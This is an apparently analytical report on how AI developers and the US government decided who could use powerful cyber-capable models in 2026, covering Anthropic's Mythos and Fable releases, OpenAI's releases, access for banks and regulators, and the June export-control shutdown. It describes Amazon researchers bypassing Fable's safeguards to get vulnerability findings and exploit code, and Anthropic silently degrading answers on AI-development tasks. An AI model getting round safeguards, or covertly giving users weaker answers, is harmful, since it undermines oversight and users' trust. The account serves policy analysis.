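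The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic had been equally likely to announce the expansion on any of 40 working days around that time, the chance of its choosing the day after the filing would have been one in 40. But an announcement within a week before or after the filing would have looked almost as suspicious, and that covers about ten of the 40 days, so the chance of a similar coincidence would have been about one in four. The expansion also required Anthropic to recruit about 150 organisations and check their security, which would have taken much longer than a day.

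A desire for publicity also doesn't explain why outsiders confirmed the model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute did so in its tests, and Mozilla did so while repairing Firefox. Thompson compared Anthropic's warnings in Stratechery to those of the boy who cried wolf, but noted that the wolf eventually comes in that story.

If Anthropic had been exaggerating the danger to impress investors, we might expect its prospectus to emphasise the danger. Readers disagree about whether it did. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) thought the list of risks was perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. She noted that about 94 of roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business, including the use of its models to attack infrastructure. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness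 to pay for safety.

Neither reading of the prospectus helps much in explaining why Anthropic didn't release the model in April. Companies have to describe serious risks in a prospectus and can be sued for leaving one out, so a company that had exaggerated the danger and one that had been sincere might well write similar warnings. Publicity probably did benefit Anthropic, and its executives must have known that it would, but that doesn't show that they would have released the model in April if they had not been planning to sell shares.

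### Thompson's wider argument

Thompson's criticism goes beyond Mythos. In June he argued in Stratechery that Anthropic's safety rules consistently serve its business. Storing prompts for 30 days helps Anthropic find jailbreaks, but also gives it records that it could later decide to train its models on. Limiting the API in favour of products for particular jobs reduces misuse, but it also lets Anthropic deal more directly with end users.

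He thought the argument from safety was so effective because Anthropic's leaders believed it, which let them hire idealistic researchers and act in the company's interest with a clear conscience. He compared them with Apple, which describes its self-interested decisions as good for users and is often right. He worried that people so sure of their good intentions were building a technology that could rival the power of states.

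Amodei's October post is the most detailed reply, although he addressed it to another critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. They included delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, supporting a California safety law, and keeping biology safeguards so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

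Two of these decisions had drawbacks for Anthropic that outsiders can check, at least roughly. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, and the government then told federal agencies to stop using them. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases. The strict safeguards on Fable drew well-documented complaints from users. The data storage rule, which was not on Amodei's list, also seems to have hurt the business. Mowshowitz named it as one of several reasons for slower third-quarter growth, along with unpopular Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra.

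Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that the nine decisions were costly, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had revised its safety policy to drop its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, but it also gives Anthropic more room to release a model when waiting would be expensive.

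Thompson's forecasts are a better test than either side's list because he made them before the events. He suspected that Anthropic would eventually train on the data it stored from business customers. So far it has moved in the other direction, designing a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. He also forecast that Anthropic would favour specialised products and restrict the API. Claude Security fits the first part, but Fable 5.2 is still available through the API.

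Anthropic's legal structure gives its leaders unusual freedom to put safety before profit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). After the IPO, a company belonging to the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, although a separate trust will choose most of the directors. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to force the early release of a model, but they would also find it hard to object if the founders cite safety to justify decisions that mainly strengthen the company.

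### The hidden limits on AI development

One of Anthropic's decisions in June fits Thompson's argument particularly well. When the company launched Fable 5, it limited how useful the model was to people building their own frontier language models. The limits covered work such as designing AI chips, preparing systems for a model's first and largest round of training, and connecting many computers to train one model.

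Users are told when Fable's other safeguards intervene, but they were not told when these limits did. Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, use steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal calculations that push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or apply a small amount of extra training that made the model worse at these tasks. The user would still get an answer, but a less useful one. Anthropic publicly disclosed the method in the system card, but customers could not tell whether the limits had affected a particular answer.

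Anthropic expected the limits to affect about one request in 3,300, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It justified them on safety grounds, saying that Fable might speed up other developers who would build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It also noted that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

Critics were more concerned with what Anthropic had shown it was willing to do than with the number of requests. Thompson argued that the company had demonstrated that it could and would silently alter its models to get the policy outcome it wanted. Anthropic was then in its dispute with the US military, which had called it a supply chain risk, and Thompson thought the hidden limits supported some of the worst fears of Anthropic's critics. He also inferred that Anthropic did not believe anyone else should build frontier models.

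Anthropic soon replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback, so it gave up the secrecy but kept the restriction.

Both safety and self-interest would lead Anthropic to restrict this kind of work, so we cannot infer from the restriction alone which mattered more. Anthropic's use of its own models is better evidence. According to Nolan, it told investors that Claude writes a large and growing share of its code and increasingly performs its research. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan. Anthropic was therefore trying to keep its competitors, rather than everyone, from using AI to accelerate AI development. That makes sense as a safety measure only if Anthropic is a more careful developer than they are.

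The secrecy had a practical purpose, since people find it harder to get around a restriction they cannot detect. Still, the quick reversal suggests that customers have some influence over a company's safety rules when they know the rules exist. They would have had none here if Anthropic had left the limits out of the system card.

### OpenAI's customers changed more than its release policy

The source of most of OpenAI's revenue changed while the company stayed the same, which makes its case close to a natural experiment. If selling to businesses led developers to restrict access, OpenAI should have become more restrictive as its business sales grew.

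OpenAI's decisions appear at first to fit its commercial incentives. In February, when consumers still supplied most of its revenue, it put fewer blocks on a model that anyone could use. By November, it was giving GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers. But by its own assessment, its models had also become much more dangerous, rising from High to Critical, which could explain the change even if the revenue mix played no part.

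GPT-6 Astra is a better test of whether gaining business customers made OpenAI favour limited releases. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and released it in September, after business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue. Selected organisations had access for only days before OpenAI began selling it to the public. If its new customers had had that effect, OpenAI would have had good reason to wait longer.

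Friar's remarks to shareholders suggest why business sales did not have that effect. She said that business customers had stopped letting staff spend on AI without a set limit and now looked at what they got for their money. OpenAI responded by cutting prices across its range. Most of these customers want good, affordable help with ordinary work, which a developer can supply with a model it also sells to everyone else.

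Advertising has had little visible influence so far. OpenAI launched Astra only for paying customers, whereas a company that depended on advertisers would want as many people as possible to use its best model. Advertising made up 2.5% of revenue, which was probably too little to outweigh the cost of serving such a model for free.

The difference in computing capacity between the two companies may matter more than the difference in their customers. After Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI told its investors that it had added capacity faster and more consistently than Anthropic had, according to a Bloomberg report that Thompson quotes in Stratechery. OpenAI could therefore support a broad release in April more easily. It also had a reason to make this claim, because some critics had called its build-out too costly.

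### Google, Meta and Amazon

Google has so many sources of revenue that its commercial incentives don't clearly predict its decisions. It sells advertising, cloud services and its own Gemini models. It also owns part of Anthropic, supplies the company with chips, resells Claude and belongs to Project Glasswing. Google can gain from a limited release of Mythos as a partner and shareholder, and from a broad release as a cloud company, so almost any decision it made would fit one of these interests.

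Meta is a simpler case because it relies on advertising for revenue and has no cloud business. In April it released Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI laboratory. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, and Thompson urged it to do so again, but it did not publish Muse Spark's weights at launch. It has therefore made both open and closed releases with the same source of revenue. Meta did seek a large audience for Muse, as an advertising company would be expected to. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), its chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by October. Muse Spark was not among the strongest models, so its release is weak evidence of how Meta would handle one that was.

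Amazon has moved towards open weights. On 1 December it released Ergo, a model anyone can download, as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Releasing an open model fits the incentives of a cloud company, which can sell computing capacity to people who run it. But Amazon also earns money from closed models, because it resells Claude and owns a stake in Anthropic. In one quarter it booked more income from that stake than from its advertising business, according to Rijo.

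### Developers that give their weights away

Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 model in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Like Amazon, it competes with American companies that sell stronger models. A developer in that position gives up less by publishing the weights, because fewer customers would have paid a high price for the model. The model is also usually less dangerous. Distance from the frontier could therefore explain these open releases just as well as the companies' revenue does.

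Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn is more informative because the model roughly matched Mythos 5 in hacking tests. Moonshot published the model's weights anyway, while Anthropic was selling its Mythos models only to vetted customers. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits.

Commercial incentives explain Moonshot's decision to release its weights well. Moonshot had far fewer business customers to protect than Anthropic, and it could hope that free weights would win users worldwide who might otherwise choose an American model. Most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people. But Chinese developers also work under different laws, have less access to advanced chips and may judge the danger differently, all of which could also have influenced the decision. These causes are hard to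 separate because no Chinese company with a customer base like Anthropic's, or American company with one like Moonshot's, has yet had to make the choice.

### Too few cases to isolate the cause

The evidence for the simple account from April comes from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. If each had tossed a coin to choose between a limited and a broad release, there would have been a one in four chance that both choices matched the account. Analysts also proposed the account after seeing what the companies had done, which makes the match even weaker evidence.

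By the autumn, both companies earned most of their money from businesses, had stronger models, and offered a public version with safeguards alongside a restricted one. Because these changes happened together, they do not show whether revenue or the models' danger drives release policy.

Comparisons within one company are more useful, since its revenue hardly changes from one week to the next. On 9 June Anthropic sold the same model to the public for most work and restricted it for a few dangerous subjects. OpenAI sold Astra to the public within days, but two months later it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version with extra security training, only to selected customers. Each company had the same investors and broadly the same customers for both products, so the difference in access almost certainly came from what the models could do.

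Commercial incentives may better explain the differences between the companies. Anthropic withheld its first Mythos-class model from the public for nine weeks after announcing it, while OpenAI withheld Astra for only days. Revenue might explain some of that gap, but other possible explanations are OpenAI's larger computing capacity, its greater willingness to take risks, and the better safeguards available by September. Pressure from the US government also affected several releases.

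Internal records could settle much of this by showing when Anthropic had enough chips to sell Mythos Preview and when the classifiers passed their tests. The prospectus gives neither date. The chip shortage explains the delay if the classifiers were ready in May and Anthropic waited for SpaceX's computers, but not if Anthropic had enough chips in April and held the model back until the classifiers passed.

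## Who is left out when companies choose the users?

When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026, everyone else had to wait or ask to join. Axios reported that other organisations spent the next two months lobbying the company for access. Security firms wanted the model for their products, and operators of critical infrastructure wanted it to check their own systems.

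### Banks and their regulators waited for months

We know most about the banks, because central bankers complained in public. In April the US Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the country's largest banks to warn them about Mythos. The Fed itself had no access to the model for at least three months after that, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

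Several of the banks it supervises did have access. Anthropic had publicly named only JPMorganChase, but Reuters' *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) reported that Bank of America had belonged to Project Glasswing from the start. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon had joined by May, according to S&P Global. A regulator without the model must rely on what the banks choose to tell it about their flaws.

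European banks waited longer. In late April, one of Reuters' sources expected them to get access within days or weeks. Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had already argued that all relevant institutions should have the model to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, said European banks needed it to protect themselves, according to Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026).

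On 7 July the European Central Bank gave euro zone banks until 31 October to plan their defences against AI-enabled attacks. *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* (Canepa) reported that these banks still could not use Mythos. A week later, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* (Seers) reported that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the local operations of American lenders.

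The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had to wait. Anthropic proposed giving it access in late May, but ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only around September, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. ENISA did not get the newer version and could use Mythos 5 only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

By contrast, ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI had approached the European Commission in the spring, when George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for the company, wrote to offer access to an earlier model (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

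Anthropic was only partly responsible for these delays. CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking* reports that Anthropic had asked to admit more organisations, but that the White House opposed this, citing security risks. The US government later restricted foreign access directly. But Anthropic and the Europeans also spent months negotiating what ENISA could do with the model, Techzine reported.

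### Are the developers gatekeepers?

Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios argued that they now also compete on access to AI models, which makes Anthropic and OpenAI a new centre of power in the industry.

Suppose two equally skilled firms offer to test a bank's systems. One has access to Mythos and needs a week, while the other needs a month. The bank will probably hire the faster firm, so Anthropic has influenced which firm succeeds, even if it never intended to. It could also favor firms deliberately, by giving access to companies that buy a lot from it or own part of it.

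The list of founding partners gives some reason for suspicion. It included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all invest in Anthropic and resell its models. It also included CrowdStrike, a large security vendor whose smaller competitors had to wait.

But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run much of the world's software, so they would belong on any list of companies chosen for their importance. Google competes directly with Anthropic in AI, and Anthropic also admitted open-source groups that could bring it little revenue. The founding list is therefore consistent with both Anthropic's stated purpose and favouritism.

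A better test would be whether Anthropic turned away equally important companies that had no business ties to it. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic declined to name the roughly 150 organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Secrecy may improve security, since intruders could use a public list to choose targets. An independent auditor could still check the list in confidence.

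In June Anthropic chose partners based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. In most cases, an attack could harm more than 100 million people. This favours companies with customers around the world. An attack that shut down every bank in Sweden would be a national emergency, but it would directly affect only about 10 million people.

In July, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that developers often do not explain who qualifies for restricted models or how they decide. Anthropic made its criteria more specific in October, when it opened Mythos to applicants through its verification programme. Appeals remain a weakness. Neither Anthropic's June announcement nor OpenAI's April announcement mentioned a way to challenge a refusal, and OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a verification decision.

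The developers have the power to favour some companies over others, but there is little evidence that they have used it for that purpose. Competition also limits this power. ENISA could test OpenAI's models while it waited for Anthropic's, and since November anyone has been able to download the comparable Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer is therefore a powerful gatekeeper only while its model is well ahead of the alternatives. Mythos kept that lead for several months, which is a long time for a small security firm that is losing customers.

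### When a repair protects people without access

Anthropic defended its short list of partners by arguing that their repairs also protect people who never use the model. Once Microsoft has fixed a flaw in Windows, for example, giving Mythos to every hospital that installs the update would add little protection against that flaw and would create more accounts for attackers to steal.

This argument works well for common, well-maintained software, such as an operating system or a web browser, but much less well for the mixture of programs a hospital uses. In *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* (Becker's Hospital Review), Glynn Stanton, the head of technology at Yale New Haven Health, said healthcare relies on old platforms that nobody will issue patches for. Hospitals also update slowly, because they can't easily switch off systems that doctors are using.

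Suppose a hospital runs 200 programs. Companies with access to Mythos make 120 of them, small suppliers without access make 50, and nobody maintains the other 30. The companies with access can use Mythos to protect at most their own 120 programs. Giving the small suppliers access could raise that to 170. The hospital could use Mythos to look for flaws in the last 30, but it may have neither the source code nor the staff to repair them. It would probably do better to spend the money on replacing these programs or disconnecting them from the rest of its network.

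Many hospitals can't afford to do either quickly. Sha Edathumparampil, who runs technology at Baptist Health South Florida, told Becker's that thin or negative margins make advanced security tools hard to afford. He wanted hospitals and the makers of medical software to work directly with AI developers. Anthropic included some healthcare organisations in its June expansion but did not name them, so we don't know how many were hospitals.

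Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* raises the same concern about schools and utilities. It predicts that many organisations will move to cloud services run by the few companies with early access to the strongest models. The move could make these organisations safer, but it would also make them more dependent on companies that the AI developers had selected.

Defenders left out of Glasswing could still find flaws, however. The security company depthfirst reported finding 12 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, with older AI models and about $1,000 of computing. Depthfirst sells the system it used, so it has an interest in playing down the importance of the model. But its result fits Stanislav Fort's experiment with small models, so being left out probably reduced defenders' speed and their ability to test whether a flaw was exploitable more than their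 ability to find flaws.

### Grants, credits and more countries

AI companies have tried to help the organisations they left out, mostly by giving them credits to spend on AI models. Three weeks before Glasswing began, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced grants from seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, Anthropic launched the Defender Advantage Fund, the largest of the credit schemes below.

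| Scheme | Amount | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Defender Advantage Fund (Anthropic) | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help maintainers secure open-source software |
| Cybersecurity Grant Program (OpenAI) | $10 million in credits | Teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure |
| Open Defense Initiative (depthfirst) | Up to $5 million in credits | Open-source software |
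| Codex for Open Source (OpenAI) | Free scanning | More than 1,000 projects by April |
| Linux Foundation grants (seven companies) | $12.5 million | Open-source security |

The credits add up to $50 million, four times the Linux Foundation's grants. According to depthfirst, Anthropic spent roughly $10,000 searching FFmpeg for flaws, about ten times what depthfirst spent. At that price, $35 million would pay for about 3,500 such searches. But maintainers were already receiving reports faster than they could fix the flaws, and a volunteer can't use credits to pay another programmer.

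Anthropic partly accounted for this when it designed the fund. The grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating the work in ways that other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. The last could be especially valuable because it reduces the number of future reports. But Anthropic began with a few large grants, so most maintainers will benefit only if the recipients share what they build.

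OpenAI's credits went to established teams too. The first recipients included the software security firms Socket and Semgrep (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*). Requiring a track record makes waste less likely, but it excludes a rural hospital or a small water company that has never had a security team. OpenAI's later commitment of $1 billion for people who protect essential services suits these organizations better because it includes training and support.

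Anthropic also expanded into more countries in June, and its partners now include NATO. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a few Indian organisations had joined but did not name them. A few partners per country can protect widely shared software, but they do little for a local bank that wrote its own software.

### Who else could decide?

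The European Commission has the most detailed plan for changing how developers choose who gets access. It is writing a Blueprint for structured access with ENISA, due by the end of 2026. The Blueprint will set out criteria for giving access to public authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers. It will also include security requirements and a plan in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission may help member states buy access jointly, which could give smaller countries more bargaining power.

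The Blueprint will be guidance and will place no new obligations on developers, so Anthropic could follow or ignore the criteria. It might also be unable to follow them because the US government objects. Clear criteria would still make an unexplained refusal harder to defend.

Other proposals would rely more on national governments. Rohit Dhawan, an adviser to the British government and head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group, suggested that Britain designate AI companies as critical suppliers to its banks, which would put those companies under the oversight of financial regulators. Harriet Rees, another government adviser, wanted Britain to build its own models and develop relationships with AI companies in France and China. Just Security's article calls for an American strategy that gives allies meaningful access to defensive AI.

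None of these proposals would give the final decision to an independent body. Toby Shevlane suggested in 2022 that such a body could set the rules of access. It could publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and hear appeals, and it would have no shares or contracts to protect. But it would need legal power over the developer and enough experts to assess applicants quickly. If it took six months to approve a hospital's software supplier, most of the head start would be gone.

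The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* rejects restricted access altogether, arguing that it does more harm than good in the long run. One risk it cites is that countries worried about losing access to American models will turn to Chinese ones. That risk is serious, but it has to be weighed against the attacks that a model without restrictions would make easier.

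Ten months before Glasswing, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed research into limiting a general-purpose model to specific defensive functions. If such limits worked reliably, a developer could give many more users access without having to trust each of them as much.

### What researchers cannot test

Researchers outside the AI companies need access to a restricted model for a different reason, to check what it can do. Suppose a university team wants to measure how well Anthropic's strongest model can attack a simulated hospital network. The team can buy access to Fable, but Fable's safeguards will block much of the test or divert it to a weaker model. The team would learn how well the safeguards work, but not how dangerous the underlying model is.

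*Model access for third parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a growing gap between the models that AI companies' employees can use and those available to outside safety researchers. The post notes that better security would not have helped these researchers join Glasswing, because Anthropic was looking for organisations with critical software.

The discussion below the post gives some examples. One researcher said that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for work on AI control, which studies how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Someone at METR, a group that measures AI models' abilities, wrote that always having to work with Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well models can do AI research. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no version of Fable without the safeguards. But another researcher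 had used Fable to study the inner workings of small models for a day without interruption.

Some arrangements address the problem. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards before release. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give evaluation teams adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Anthropic said in June that it would prioritise safety testers in later expansions of Glasswing, and independent security researchers can now apply to its verification programme.

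These arrangements mostly help established evaluators and people who work on cybersecurity. Even a government tester can lose access when a new version comes out. The UK AI Security Institute was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos, but a source told Techzine in September that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1. A participant in the LessWrong discussion knew of no programme that researchers blocked by the limits on AI development could apply to.

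## What happened when the US government decided who got access?

In June 2026 the US government took over some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about who could use their models. Within two weeks the government caused Anthropic to withdraw two models, let one of them return for organisations the government had approved, and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a model that OpenAI wanted to sell to everyone.

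### A voluntary review

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, a week before Claude Fable 5 went on sale. He had rejected an earlier, broader draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), attributed the rejection to concerns reportedly raised by David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology.

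The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would decide using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government would choose together.

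Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although press reports often described them as a review before public release. The public might therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days. The order also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. When the government acted against Anthropic ten days later, it used export law instead.

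### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on a call scheduled for another purpose, Fortune (2026) reported. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

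On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

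Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed online.

### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

An online service can usually estimate a user's location from their internet address, which lets a company block a country. Anthropic already prohibited access from within China. But an address doesn't reveal a user's nationality, which is what Lutnick's directive depended on. Under the directive, a Canadian engineer working in Texas could not use Fable, while an American on holiday in Paris could.

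Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship of every user, including each employee who shares a company account. Governments can track exported chips by their serial numbers, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls don't work without physical checkpoints like these.

The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that barring foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick later exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and those of approved partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Their access then depended on whether their employer was approved rather than on their nationality.

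The legal basis was also uncertain. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. But people who use Fable receive only its answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls.

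The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign national. Rozenshtein still thought the overall legal framework was plausible. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

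### What did the bypass expose?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous this was.

Anthropic argued that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5. On this view, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that other tools didn't already offer.

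Sacks argued that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none was as capable as Mythos. This partly answers Anthropic's comparison, since a bypass that has revealed only simple flaws so far might later give access to much more of a stronger model's ability.

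Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report itself and told Axios that Fable had given the kind of help defenders need. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Many of these experts work in an industry that wants access to strong models, but their judgement is consistent with Anthropic's test results.

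The government has given much less evidence for its position. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global, he said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. But Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers did not think Fable had been poorly protected.

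The government may have had evidence that the public has not seen. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. Proof of such use would have made the government's case much stronger.

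Tests by the UK AI Security Institute before the launch had also given officials a better reason to worry than Amazon's report did. The institute's testers had sometimes got Fable to carry out several steps of an attack. But Anthropic had openly said that it could not prevent every jailbreak. It argued that no frontier developer could release a model if any narrow bypass were enough to have it withdrawn.

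The government's earlier conflict with Anthropic made the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. The public evidence suggests that the government overreacted to this bypass, but it doesn't show whether the government acted out of hostility or excessive caution.

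### Approved customers first

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed offline for a few more days. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government could approve its users individually.

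OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol the same day. It had wanted a broad release, but at the government's request it began with about 20 organisations. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had shared the participants' identities with the government, but it objected to making such a process "the long-term default". The Associated Press reported that the administration had also approved the customers.

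| Model | Before the restrictions | Restricted access | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | On sale from 9 June | None from 12 June | Restored 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners from 9 June | None from 12 June; approved US organisations from 26 June | Not offered |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not yet released | About 20 organisations from 26 June | From 9 July |

Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so and no right of appeal.

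Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, and provide computing power for government research. It had already trained its new classifier to block the technique Amazon reported.

GPT-5.6 Sol became generally available on 9 July, after CAISI evaluated it and the administration approved the release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had taken part. According to Quartz (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* noted that there were still no binding standards for releasing such models.

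### From private to political selection

In April OpenAI objected to deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves, but by late June it was limiting its own model to customers known to the government. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing "company by company" without a law, a process or oversight, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

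There are good reasons to involve a government. It may have intelligence about attackers that a developer lacks, it can consider harm to people who never buy the product, and it answers to voters, at least in principle. But voters can't judge a decision if they don't know who applied, who was refused or what test the officials used, and OpenAI did not name its first customers.

Letting the government choose who gets access also creates conflicts of interest. Officials might favour a friendly company or punish a critic. Altman confirmed in July that talks with the administration about a possible government equity stake were continuing. A government that owned shares in a developer would have a financial interest in decisions about releases by that developer and its competitors.

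A competitor could also exploit the process by reporting a minor bypass in a rival's model. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, though there is no evidence that it reported the flaw to gain an advantage. A public standard for how serious a bypass must be to warrant action would make it harder for companies to use such reports against rivals. It would also give researchers a clearer idea of what will happen if they report one.

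Case-by-case intervention may also discourage AI companies from being transparent with the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could have this effect. The risk is greatest if a company that volunteers information about its model is treated more strictly than one that stays silent.

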